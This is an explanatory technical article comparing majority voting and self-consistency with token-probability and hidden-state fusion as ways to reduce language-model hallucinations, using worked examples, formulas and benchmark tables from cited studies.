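# Majority voting over sampled answers versus combining internal representations for reducing hallucinations in language models

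## Where answers can be combined: text, token probabilities or hidden states

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It sometimes hallucinates, meaning that it states a false or unsupported factual claim as if it were true. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, trace these errors to every stage of a model's development and conclude that no single remedy removes them.

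Some methods for reducing hallucinations ask the same question several times and return the most common answer. This is called majority voting, or self-consistency when all the answers come from one model. Other methods combine several models, or several passes through one model, before any answer is finished. They combine either the probabilities for the next token or the hidden states, which are the vectors of numbers from which a model computes those probabilities. Few studies compare voting with hidden-state fusion directly, and fewer still count hallucinations. Most tests used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so their results may not hold for the frontier models of 2026.

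### One question through a model

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a language model turns each token into a vector, which a stack of layers then updates in sequence (Xiao and Zhu, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2026). In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, while the 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers.

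By the last layer, the vector at the word "is" carries information from the whole prompt. A final matrix converts it into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

Pr(y) = exp(u_y / β) / Σ_v exp(u_v / β)

Here u_y is the score of token y, the sum runs over all candidate tokens v, and β is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. Suppose Canberra scores 2.0, Sydney 1.5 and Melbourne 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 57%, 35% and 8%. At 0.5 they become 72%, 27% and 1%, and at 2 they become 47%, 36% and 17%. Temperature never changes their order, so if Sydney had the highest score, lowering the temperature would only make the wrong answer more frequent.

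The software then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software appends the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. A complete answer drawn at random is called a sample. Two samples can diverge at any token, and each then continues from its own earlier text, so a paragraph that opens with Sydney will probably stay on Sydney.

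Runs at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) often produce different text, even though they should match. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to how servers batch requests from many users. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The size of the batch changes the order of additions inside the model, which slightly changes token scores. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one is chosen. Disagreement between runs at temperature 0 is therefore a poor substitute for real sampling.

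### The three points of combination

Output-level ensembling combines finished answers by voting, selecting one or merging their claims. It needs only the answers' text, so it also works with models whose owners don't provide access to token probabilities or hidden states.

Token-probability averaging combines predictions from several models or passes at every token. Each model or pass m computes a distribution p_m for the next token, and the system takes the weighted mean, p(y) = Σ_m w_m p_m(y), where w_m is the weight given to m. The system picks one token from that mean and adds it to the text, and every model or pass continues from there.

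Representation-level ensembling, or hidden-state fusion, combines hidden states from several models or passes before token probabilities are computed. It then uses the combined vector to predict the next token.

The stage at which answers are combined can change the result. Suppose that one model reads three wordings of the Australian question. For two of them it gives Sydney 51% and Canberra 49%, and for the third it gives Canberra 95% and Sydney 5%. A vote over the three top answers returns Sydney, two to one. Averaging the probabilities gives Canberra 64%. Averaging the three final hidden states and applying the output matrix once gives Canberra 72%, because this is equivalent to averaging the logits, which gives the confident prediction more influence. Combining hidden states at an earlier layer has no such simple formula, since the remaining layers transform the mixture. With either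 kind of averaging, one confident wrong answer could also outweigh two hesitant correct ones.

Token probabilities and hidden states are both difficult to combine across different models. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of ensembles, describes how models split text using different vocabularies, so their lists of probabilities do not line up. Hidden states are even harder to match because they may differ in length, as in the two Llama models, and the same position in two vectors may not represent the same thing.

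Some papers classify these methods differently. *AdaFuse* (2026) sorts ensembles into sample-level, span-level and token-level methods, where a span is a short stretch of text that the system chooses before continuing. It has no category for methods that combine hidden states. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (2025) describes methods that map token distributions into a "shared representation space", but despite that phrase, these methods still combine token probabilities.

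Some systems read hidden states without altering them. For example, a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from a hidden state, can score ten finished answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This is a mixed case because hidden states inform the choice, but it is not fusion because the system combines nothing until the answers are complete.

"Representation-level fusion" also has a different established meaning. In their survey *From Parameters to Behaviors*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the term for methods that build one new model from several, guided by hidden states. For instance, activation sizes may determine how heavily each source model's weights count in the merger, or training may pull the new model's hidden states towards those of its sources. The finished model then runs alone, and the survey explicitly excludes ensembles. Hidden-state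 fusion at answering time, by contrast, runs every source model or pass for each question.

### Random and persistent errors

Repetition reduces some errors but not others. Averaging repeated laboratory readings shrinks random error but doesn't correct a faulty calibration, as *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) explains. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) applies the same distinction to data that software extracts from scientific papers. A single scanning error stands out from the correct values in other papers, which outnumber it. But if the software misreads a unit the same way in every paper, the wrong values can outnumber the correct ones, and then no purely statistical check can identify them as wrong.

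Some of a language model's errors are random and change from sample to sample, while others persist. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) studied a similar distinction by varying the prompt while keeping the question the same. They tested 16 open models of roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, they used 50 orderings of the worked examples that precede each question. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they used 20 orderings of the answer options.

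A benchmark exhibits prompt multiplicity if two of these prompts lead the model to different answers on at least one question. Its ambiguity is the share of questions where this happens. For each question, Ganesh and colleagues compute the chance that two randomly chosen prompts yield the same answer. They call this score self-consistency, though it measures agreement and involves no vote. A question with a score of at least 0.8 counts as prompt-agnostic, and wrong answers to such questions are the persistent errors. Everything below 0.8 counts as randomness, even if the usual prompt produces the right answer. With two competing answers, a score of 0.8 means that about 89% of prompts lead to the same one, so a persistent error may not appear under every prompt.

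Average scores don't show how often a model changes its answer from prompt to prompt. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both answered about 35% of Med-HALT correctly, with a standard deviation across prompts below half a percentage point. Yet Llama 2 changed its answer on 61% of the questions and Llama 3 on 31%. On TruthfulQA, ambiguity was only about 17% to 23% for the largest models of each family, and most of their errors were persistent. The comparison between benchmarks is rough because shuffling answer options may disturb a model more than shuffling examples, and because the number of prompts differs. More prompts mean more ambiguity, since a single deviating prompt makes a question ambiguous, but TruthfulQA had lower ambiguity even with more prompts.

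Two of the questions show the difference. Llama 3 8B Instruct persistently answered Rosa Parks when asked who was the first person in the American civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. The correct answer is Claudette Colvin, who refused nine months earlier and is much less famous. When the same model was asked for the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth, its answers varied between one, two, three and four.

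As the number of samples grows, a majority vote settles on the modal answer, which is the one the model is most likely to give. If the model answers Canberra 57% of the time, a single sample is wrong 43% of the time, but a large vote is almost never wrong. If the probabilities of Canberra and Sydney are swapped, a single sample is right 35% of the time, but a large vote is almost never right. Voting can therefore correct random errors when the modal answer is right, but when the model persistently favors a wrong answer, voting discards the right answers that turn up by chance.

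Ganesh and colleagues varied prompts, whereas voting usually draws many samples from one prompt. An error may recur in every sample from one prompt but disappear when the prompt is reworded, so drawing more samples from the original prompt will not expose it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B free-form factual questions with paraphrases, different instructions and different decoding settings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the wrong answers were corrected by at least one variation and 36% by none; the small remainder contained an admission of uncertainty.

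The 62% does not predict how many errors voting would correct. Among errors that some variation corrected, a median of 17% of the 30 paraphrases elicited the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. An answer that rare wins a vote only if the wrong answers are split among many alternatives. Whether any variation corrected an error does predict how well other methods work on it. Averaged over seven methods that rely on uncertainty, 29.5% of the detected errors in the correctable group were corrected, against 3.9% in the group that no variation had corrected.

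Papers use different names for the two kinds of error. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) call them transient and stubborn hallucinations in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, while *The Detectability Gap* (2026) calls them flickering and ghost hallucinations. Some researchers use "confabulation" for random guesses, but Kim and colleagues use it for errors that no rewording corrects, which may include wrong answers that keep changing.

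### What counts as an improvement

Put 100 questions to a system and sort its replies into correct, false and withheld. Accuracy is the share of all questions with a correct reply. The rate of false answers is the share with a false reply, and the abstention rate is the share that the system declines to answer. The three add up to 100%, as in these invented results:

| System | Correct | False | Withheld |
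|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One sample per question | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Majority vote, always answers | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| One sample, withholds 15 wrong answers | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| One sample, withholds 22 wrong and 8 right answers | 52 | 18 | 30 |

When a system answers every question, each additional correct answer means one fewer false answer. When it can abstain, false answers can fall without correct answers rising. In the third row, false answers fall by 15 while correct answers stay at 60. In the fourth, false answers fall by more than half, but correct answers also fall by eight. If a paper reported accuracy only on the questions answered, that last system would show a rise from 60% to 74%.

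Instructions alone can make models admit doubt more often. When Kim and colleagues added a prompt inviting the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of errors that no variation corrected and for which the model never admitted doubt fell from 36% to 4%. Most of these errors moved to the uncertain category. The models had gained no knowledge, and the share of errors that some variation could correct barely changed.

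To decide which answers to withhold, a system needs a detector that scores how doubtful each answer is. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer is ranked as more doubtful than a random right one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. With 60 right and 40 wrong answers there are 2,400 possible pairs, and a detector that orders 1,920 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.8. AUROC doesn't measure how many wrong answers reach the user, which depends on where the system sets its threshold for withholding.

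An uncertainty score doesn't necessarily track correctness either. Ganesh and colleagues tested four detection scores on three benchmarks. At the 5% significance level, the scores separated consistent from inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 score-benchmark combinations, and correct from incorrect answers in six. They concluded that the scores detect consistency and not correctness, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

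## Majority voting over short answers

Voting is simplest when every answer is a number, a name or a letter, because software can then check whether two answers match. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for such questions and named it self-consistency. It has three steps:

1. A prompt shows the model a few worked examples in which reasoning comes before the answer (a chain of thought), followed by the new question. Wang and colleagues wrote eight examples for arithmetic and four to seven for each set of commonsense questions.
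2. The software samples m outputs from this prompt. Each output i contains a reasoning path r_i and a final answer a_i. Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7.
3. A parser extracts the final answers, and the software returns the most frequent one. For arithmetic, the parser took the first number after the words "The answer is".

In symbols, the vote returns

â = argmax_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

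where the sum runs over the m samples, and 1(a_i = a) is 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 if it did not. The parser has to treat "18" and "$18.00" as the same answer, or it will split their votes. Small votes also produce ties, which papers break in different ways. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, use the samples' log-probabilities, while Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, takes the tied answer that comes first alphabetically.

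### Adding up reasoning paths

In one of the arithmetic questions, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM 540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Sampling produced two correct solutions. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both count as votes for 25, despite their different reasoning.

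The vote therefore sums over reasoning paths. The probability that a model gives the answer a to a question q is

P(a | q) = Σ_r P(r, a | q)

where the sum runs over every path r that the model could write. Nobody could list them all, but each sample draws a path and its answer together, so the share of samples that end in a estimates the whole sum.

Suppose the model can begin Henry's problem with one of three tokens. The first has a probability of 45% and always leads to 40. The other two have probabilities of 30% and 25% and always lead to 25. Greedy decoding picks the 45% token and answers 40. But 25 is the most probable answer overall, at 55%, so a majority vote over many samples returns it.

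Temperature can change this result. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 turns the three probabilities into 57%, 25% and 18%. Their order stays the same, but 40 is now the modal answer, so the vote returns it. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) reports that, in practice, the accuracy at which voting levels off depends on the temperature.

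When a model answers in a single token without reasoning first, there is only one path to each answer. Greedy decoding therefore returns the most probable answer, and a large vote gives the same result. Voting can differ slightly from greedy decoding on longer direct answers, since several wordings may share a meaning, but most of its advantage comes from having many ways to reach the same answer.

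### Convergence on the modal answer

By the law of large numbers, the share of samples that give each answer approaches that answer's probability as the number of samples grows, so a large vote settles on the modal answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that benchmark accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is correct.

The gain from a very large vote, compared with one random sample, is therefore

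gain = average over questions q of [1(the correct answer to q is modal) − p_q]

where p_q is the chance that one sample answers q correctly. A question whose modal answer is correct contributes a gain of 1 − p_q, and any other question contributes a loss of p_q. Bay and Yearick call the limit a ceiling, but a small vote can do better than a large one when many of the modal answers are wrong.

With two possible answers, the binomial distribution gives the exact chance that the vote is right:

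| Chance that one sample is right | 5 votes | 15 votes | Very many votes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.787 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.213 | 0 |

For the first entry, at least three of the five samples must be right. The chances of exactly three, four and five are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683. If half of a benchmark's questions were of each type, one sample would score 50% on average, and so would a majority vote over any odd number of samples, because the gains on one half would cancel the losses on the other.

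With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. Suppose its probability is 0.35 and four wrong answers have probabilities of 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. A single sample is wrong 65% of the time, but a vote over very many samples is almost always right. A vote over five samples, with ties broken at random, is right about 45% of the time. If all the wrong samples agreed on one answer, its probability would be 0.65 and a large vote would almost always return that wrong answer. A record of how often each sample was right therefore doesn't determine how accurate a vote would be. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) makes this point formally and derives the range of voting accuracies consistent with such incomplete records.

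The number of samples needed depends on how far the modal answer leads the runner-up. If that lead is γ and there are A possible answers, a bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) implies that K samples return the modal answer with a probability of at least

1 − (A − 1) exp(−Kγ² / 2)

Halving the lead therefore quadruples the number of samples the bound requires. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the lead is 0.2, and the bound guarantees that a majority vote over 150 samples returns the modal answer at least 95% of the time. The bound is conservative, since an exact binomial calculation shows that fewer than 70 samples are enough.

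A majority vote over five samples can be far from converging when a model's answers vary widely. Yang and colleagues drew five samples per math question from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and got 3.8 different answers on average. In 72% of cases, the winning answer had at most two votes, so it won partly by chance.

### Independent samples and Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to voters who choose independently between two options and each have the same probability p of being right. As voters are added, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if p is below 0.5.

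The theorem applies exactly to repeated samples of one question with two possible answers, as in the table above. Its predictions can be wrong when someone uses a model's average accuracy on a benchmark as p. If a model that scores 60% has a 0.6 chance of answering each question correctly, 15 votes raise its score to 79%, and a very large number of votes raises it to nearly 100%. But if it always answers the same 60 of 100 questions correctly and always gets the other 40 wrong, voting leaves its score at 60%.

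For a given prompt, the software draws each sample separately from the same probabilities, so the samples are statistically independent. But they are not independent evidence about the truth, because the same trained model sets those probabilities and any false association it has learned affects every sample.

Bay and Yearick measured both kinds of dependence in Llama 3.2 1B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. The model had answered each problem 256 times in each of five sessions. They used a correlation that is 0 if samples are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Within a problem, it was 0.0007, so repeated samples were almost perfectly independent. Across the benchmark, the correlation between two samples of the same problem was 0.40, because some problems are much harder for the model than others.

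When questions vary in difficulty, the theorem's limit is no longer 1. With enough samples, a strict majority is right on the questions where p_q exceeds 0.5, which were only 20% of the problems in this log. The most frequent answer was right on 45%. More than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but where the wrong answers were so scattered that no single one was more common than the right answer.

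A large winning margin doesn't show that an answer is correct either. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the winner's share of the votes approaches the probability of the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. With few samples, the share overestimates this probability on average. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the winner of a five-sample vote receives 70% of the votes on average.

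### Gains since 2022

Most of the following results concern accuracy. Because these votes almost always return an answer, higher accuracy also means fewer false final answers.

Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question and compared the majority vote with greedy decoding. Voting raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 35.8% to 48.3% on the algebra questions of AQuA. In general, larger models gained more. UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, rose from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. On AQuA, UL2 scored 19.7% with one random sample and 23.6% with greedy decoding, so the gain from voting would be larger if measured against a random sample.

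Random sampling helped more than varying the prompt. LaMDA 137B, another Google model, scored 17.1% on GSM8K with greedy decoding. Voting over its greedy answers to 40 prompts, each with the worked examples in a different order, raised this to 19.2%, while voting over 40 answers sampled from one prompt raised it to 27.7%.

Some open models still gain substantially from voting, but scores on many of the original tests are now near perfect, which leaves little room for improvement. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested voting with Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested it on the American law school admission test. Bahuguna used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

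| Model and test | One answer | Vote | Samples | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| PaLM 540B, GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 40 | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | up to 10,000 | Bay and Yearick |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 93% | 97% | up to 10,000 | Bay and Yearick |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 27% | 45% | 256 | Bay and Yearick |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA Diamond | 34.2% | 36.9% | 64 | Bahuguna |
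| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | 98% | 99.6% | 15 | Loo |
| GPT-5, official LSAT | 97.4% | 97.4% | 5 | *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* |

The gain formula explains why voting can fail to raise scores when a model is almost certain to get each question right or almost certain to get it wrong. p_q is then close to 1 or 0, so a vote changes almost nothing. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five samples on 97.4% of the 77 LSAT questions. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of its first answers and turned no correct answers wrong. This raised accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, but 18 to none is too lopsided to be luck. Smaller models gained 3.9 to 4.9 points on that set, with many more answers changing in both directions. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, voting corrected 98 answers and turned 58 correct ones wrong.

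Loo concludes that voting has become wasteful for strong models. The evidence is thin, because a second model picked the answer it judged most consistent instead of counting votes, and the tests were not hard for either model evaluated. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.6-point gain also cut its error rate from 2% to 0.4%, which could justify the extra sampling where errors do serious harm. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are 2025 models, so neither result shows how voting affects a 2026 frontier model on questions it often gets wrong.

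Voting can also lower accuracy on many hard questions even when the average rises slightly. It made Qwen2.5 7B less likely to be right on 56.6% of the GPQA questions. Multi-step agents, which take actions such as searching before they answer, gained only 0 to 2 points from voting over three runs in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026). The paper attributes the small gain to early wrong actions that lead repeated runs to the same wrong answer.

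### Weighting votes by confidence

A plain vote counts every sample equally, regardless of how confident the model was in it. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the whole output. With PaLM 540B on GSM8K, this scored 59.9%, far below the plain vote's 74.4%. Sampling already produces probable outputs more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice. Adjusting the probabilities for length raised the score to 74.1%, but the adjusted values were so similar across samples that they barely changed the vote.

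Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, obtained better results by having the model assess each sample after writing it. Their method turns the confidence scores c_i into weights and adds up the weights behind each answer:

w_i = exp(c_i / T) / Σ_j exp(c_j / T)

â = argmax_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a) w_i

T controls how much confidence matters and is separate from the sampling temperature. A very large T gives every sample the same weight, as in a plain vote. When T is very small, the most confident sample determines the answer. For example, if three samples answer Sydney with a confidence of 0.4 each and two answer Canberra with 0.9 each, Sydney wins with 54% of the weight at T = 2, but Canberra wins with 64% at T = 0.5. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T for each model and confidence method using a tenth of the questions, so the method needs some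 questions with known answers.

They compared four confidence scores on nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, using two math benchmarks and two broader ones. Two of the scores were ratings stated by the model, one as 0 or 1 and the other on a scale from 0 to 100. The third was the output's length-adjusted probability. The fourth, P(True), was the probability the model assigned to the token 1 when asked to rate its output as 0 or 1. P(True) worked best. With ten samples, it matched the accuracy that plain voting reached with 18.6, which is 46% fewer samples, and the rating added only about 20 input tokens and one output token per sample. At an equal number of samples, it raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, which is less than one percentage point for a model that scores 70%.

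Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be useless for voting. If a model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, giving every easy answer a confidence of 0.95 and every hard answer 0.05 matches its accuracy perfectly. But all samples for a given question then receive the same weight, so the weights don't change the vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore measured how often a right sample received a higher score than a wrong sample for the same question. The rate was 62.3% of pairs for P(True), compared with about 50% for guessing. It was only 52.2% for the stated 0-or-1 rating, which was the best calibrated of the four scores but saved only 10% of samples.

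Bahuguna found no such signal in the probability of the answer token. For multiple-choice questions, the margin compares the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next most likely one. Across all GPQA questions, Qwen2.5 7B's right answers had a large margin slightly more often than its wrong ones, but among samples for the same question there was no detectable difference. Samples whose answer differed from the most common one typically still had margins of hundreds of millions to one. The model's reasoning has probably determined the letter by the time the model writes it. Bahuguna did not build a weighted vote from these margins, and the result covers one model, so it doesn't contradict the gains from P(True), which uses a separate question about the finished output.

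In principle, a weighted vote can choose an answer other than the most common one. With many samples, the winner is the answer whose probability multiplied by its average unnormalized weight, exp(c_i / T), is highest. If the wrong answer appears in 60% of samples and the right one in 40%, the right samples need more than 1.5 times the average weight of the wrong ones to win. An answer that never appears still can't win. Other methods take the weights from hidden states rather than the model's own rating.

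### Mirror-Consistency

Plain voting discards the losing answers, while *Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses them to guide later samples. The system compares each new answer with the majority so far. If the two differ, the model examines the reasons for the disagreement and adds advice to a checklist, which becomes part of the prompt for the next sample. At the end, the system takes an ordinary vote over all the answers.

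This makes each sample depend on what came before, which violates the convergence argument's assumption that samples are independent. A useful checklist could make the right answer more likely, but a misleading one could push all later samples toward the same error. The samples must also be generated one after another, whereas with plain voting they can all be generated at once.

Huang and colleagues compared Mirror-Consistency, which used ten reflective answers and took 19 model calls, with a plain vote over 20 samples. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen-turbo, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. Mirror-Consistency scored 1.2 points higher on average on two arithmetic benchmarks, with results ranging from 0.8 points lower to 3.9 points higher. It scored only 0.3 points higher on StrategyQA and a test of date reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that reflection can catch arithmetic slips but can't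 supply missing knowledge, though they did not test this explanation.

The reflective vote also made the winning answer's vote share a better estimate of its accuracy. On GSM8K, the average gap between the two fell from 0.081 to 0.039 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.154 to 0.102 for Qwen-turbo. The smaller gap doesn't mean that fewer false answers reached the user.

### Reasoning and factual recall

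Most evidence for voting comes from mathematics, where a model can reach the same number by several routes and slips tend to produce different wrong numbers. Questions about facts offer less of both. The plain-voting results of Huang and colleagues allow a comparison between GSM8K and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require some factual knowledge and a short inference:

| Model | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, 20 votes | StrategyQA, one answer | StrategyQA, 20 votes |
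|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.9% | 85.4% | 73.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen-turbo | 74.5% | 77.9% | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.7% | 86.5% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.7% | 95.6% | 72.9% | 73.7% |

Every model gained less on StrategyQA, although each had at least as much room to improve there. Missing knowledge may be one reason. The format is another, because with only two options, all wrong votes go to the same answer, and the right answer needs more than half the votes to win.

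Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on recall. They tested PaLM 540B on two sets of questions without giving it any documents. Compared with one greedy chain of thought, voting raised accuracy from 74.2% to 78.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 28.9% to 33.8% on HotpotQA, counting only exact matches with the reference answer. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several articles, so the improvement there may come partly from better reasoning. Loo found a gain of only 0.4 points on HotpotQA, or one question out of 250, with 20 samples from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but doesn't specify whether the model could read the supporting articles.

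None of these experiments isolates questions that depend on a single fact, such as a date of birth. On such questions, majority voting would probably not correct a persistent error like Llama 3 8B's answer of Rosa Parks, no matter how many answers were sampled.

A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true. One StrategyQA question was whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. With greedy decoding, PaLM 540B answered yes, while a sampled path correctly answered no, citing populations of about 88,000 for the city in Georgia and 95,000 for the one in New York. Wang and colleagues note that these figures are not exactly right. The vote compared only the final answers, so a user who read the whole response would have received a correct answer supported by inaccurate figures.

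## Finding the consensus in free text

A majority vote counts identical answers, but free-text answers are rarely identical. Ten sampled biographies of the same person will usually be ten different texts with one vote each. Standardizing the wording would help only a little, because a paragraph makes many claims, and two samples can agree on some and differ on others. If each claim appears in its most common version in 80% of samples, independently of the other claims, a biography with five claims has the most common version of all five 33% of the time. With 20 claims, this happens about 1% of the time, so hardly any two samples would match completely, even though a large majority of samples agree on each claim.

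Methods for free text therefore compare whole answers, sentences or claims more loosely. Selecting a whole answer limits the output to what one sample contained, including its errors. Merging sentences or claims can produce a better answer than any of the samples, but it can also drop true details that few samples mention.

### Selecting a whole answer

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, USC, that uses the model itself to look for the consensus. USC samples several responses, puts them all into one prompt and asks the same model to select the most consistent one, which the user receives unchanged.

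Chen and colleagues drew eight samples per question from Google's PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. On two sets of math problems, USC came within 0.7 percentage points of an ordinary vote. They tested truthfulness only on TruthfulQA, with free-form answers scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3 model. USC raised the share of truthful answers from 62.9% for a random sample to 67.7% with PaLM 2-L, and from 80.6% to 82.5% with GPT-3.5. They scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference, so a summary with one wrong date can still score well.

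More samples helped on TruthfulQA, but accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number rose from eight to 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that models count imperfectly and struggle with long prompts. When they shuffled the responses five times, average scores barely changed. This doesn't rule out a habit of picking the first response, since shuffling puts a random one first each time, but PaLM 2-L must have done more than that because it beat random selection. However, Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, found that the model they tested usually picked the first response from long lists. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, found the same tendency in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

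*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026) avoids the long prompt by comparing embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text. Latent Self-Consistency (LSC) appends six special summary tokens to each finished response, and the model computes their hidden states, reusing the computations it stored while writing the response. LSC then averages the six final-layer hidden states and scales the result to length 1 to get the response's embedding. Oh and Lee trained only the input vectors of the summary tokens, to make embeddings similar for responses with the same answer and dissimilar otherwise.

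LSC then computes the cosine similarity S_ij of every pair of responses, which is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction. With N responses, the score of response i is

w_i = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(S_ij / 0.5)

and the response with the highest score wins. The exponential gives close neighbors slightly more influence: a similarity of 0.9 counts 2.2 times as much as one of 0.5, where a plain average would count it 1.8 times as much. An optional step, Dynamic Top-K, compares each response only with its nearest neighbors. It estimates how many neighbors to include from the point where similarity drops most sharply.

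Oh and Lee tested three open models with ten samples per question. On the long-answer tasks where they checked this, LSC's choice belonged to the largest group of agreeing responses 92% of the time, compared with 80% for USC. A random choice would have belonged to it 76% of the time, so USC was only slightly better than chance at finding the majority. LSC's advantage did not carry over reliably to truthfulness on TruthfulQA, which GPT-4.1 scored:

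| Model | In the majority, USC | In the majority, LSC | Truthful, one sample | Truthful, USC | Truthful, LSC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 93.0% | 39.9% | 44.2% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.5% | 94.0% | 43.6% | 43.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.5% | 94.1% | 48.0% | 50.6% | 48.8% |

Dynamic Top-K raised the truthfulness of Llama 3.1 8B to 44.4%, just above its score with USC, but raised the 70B model's only to 49.3%. In their text, Oh and Lee nevertheless rank LSC above USC on this test. They explain such reversals by saying that USC sometimes departs from the majority because the model recognizes a better response. That would be especially useful on TruthfulQA, where misconceptions may dominate the samples.

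LSC added at most 0.9% to the time needed to generate the ten samples and almost no memory, while USC added 7% to 18% to the time and 8% to 20% to the memory. Both methods still require all ten samples.

*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) proposes Embedding-Based Agreement (EBA), which needs no training because it uses an existing embedding model. EBA converts each sample into a vector and groups nearby vectors into clusters, choosing the number of clusters that best separates the vectors. It then returns the sample closest to the center of the largest cluster.

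Ontalvilla and colleagues tested EBA on math, code and summarization, but not on factual accuracy. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, EBA's accuracy rose from 52.8% with one sample to 61.9% with 16 and 63.9% with 256. USC reached 60.0% with 16 samples, but more responses than that did not fit in the prompt. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, USC peaked at 70.0% with eight samples and fell to 67.5% with 128, while EBA leveled off at about 70%. On news summaries, EBA with 256 samples gained only 0.8 points on ROUGE, which measures overlap with reference summaries, and USC did worse than a random sample.

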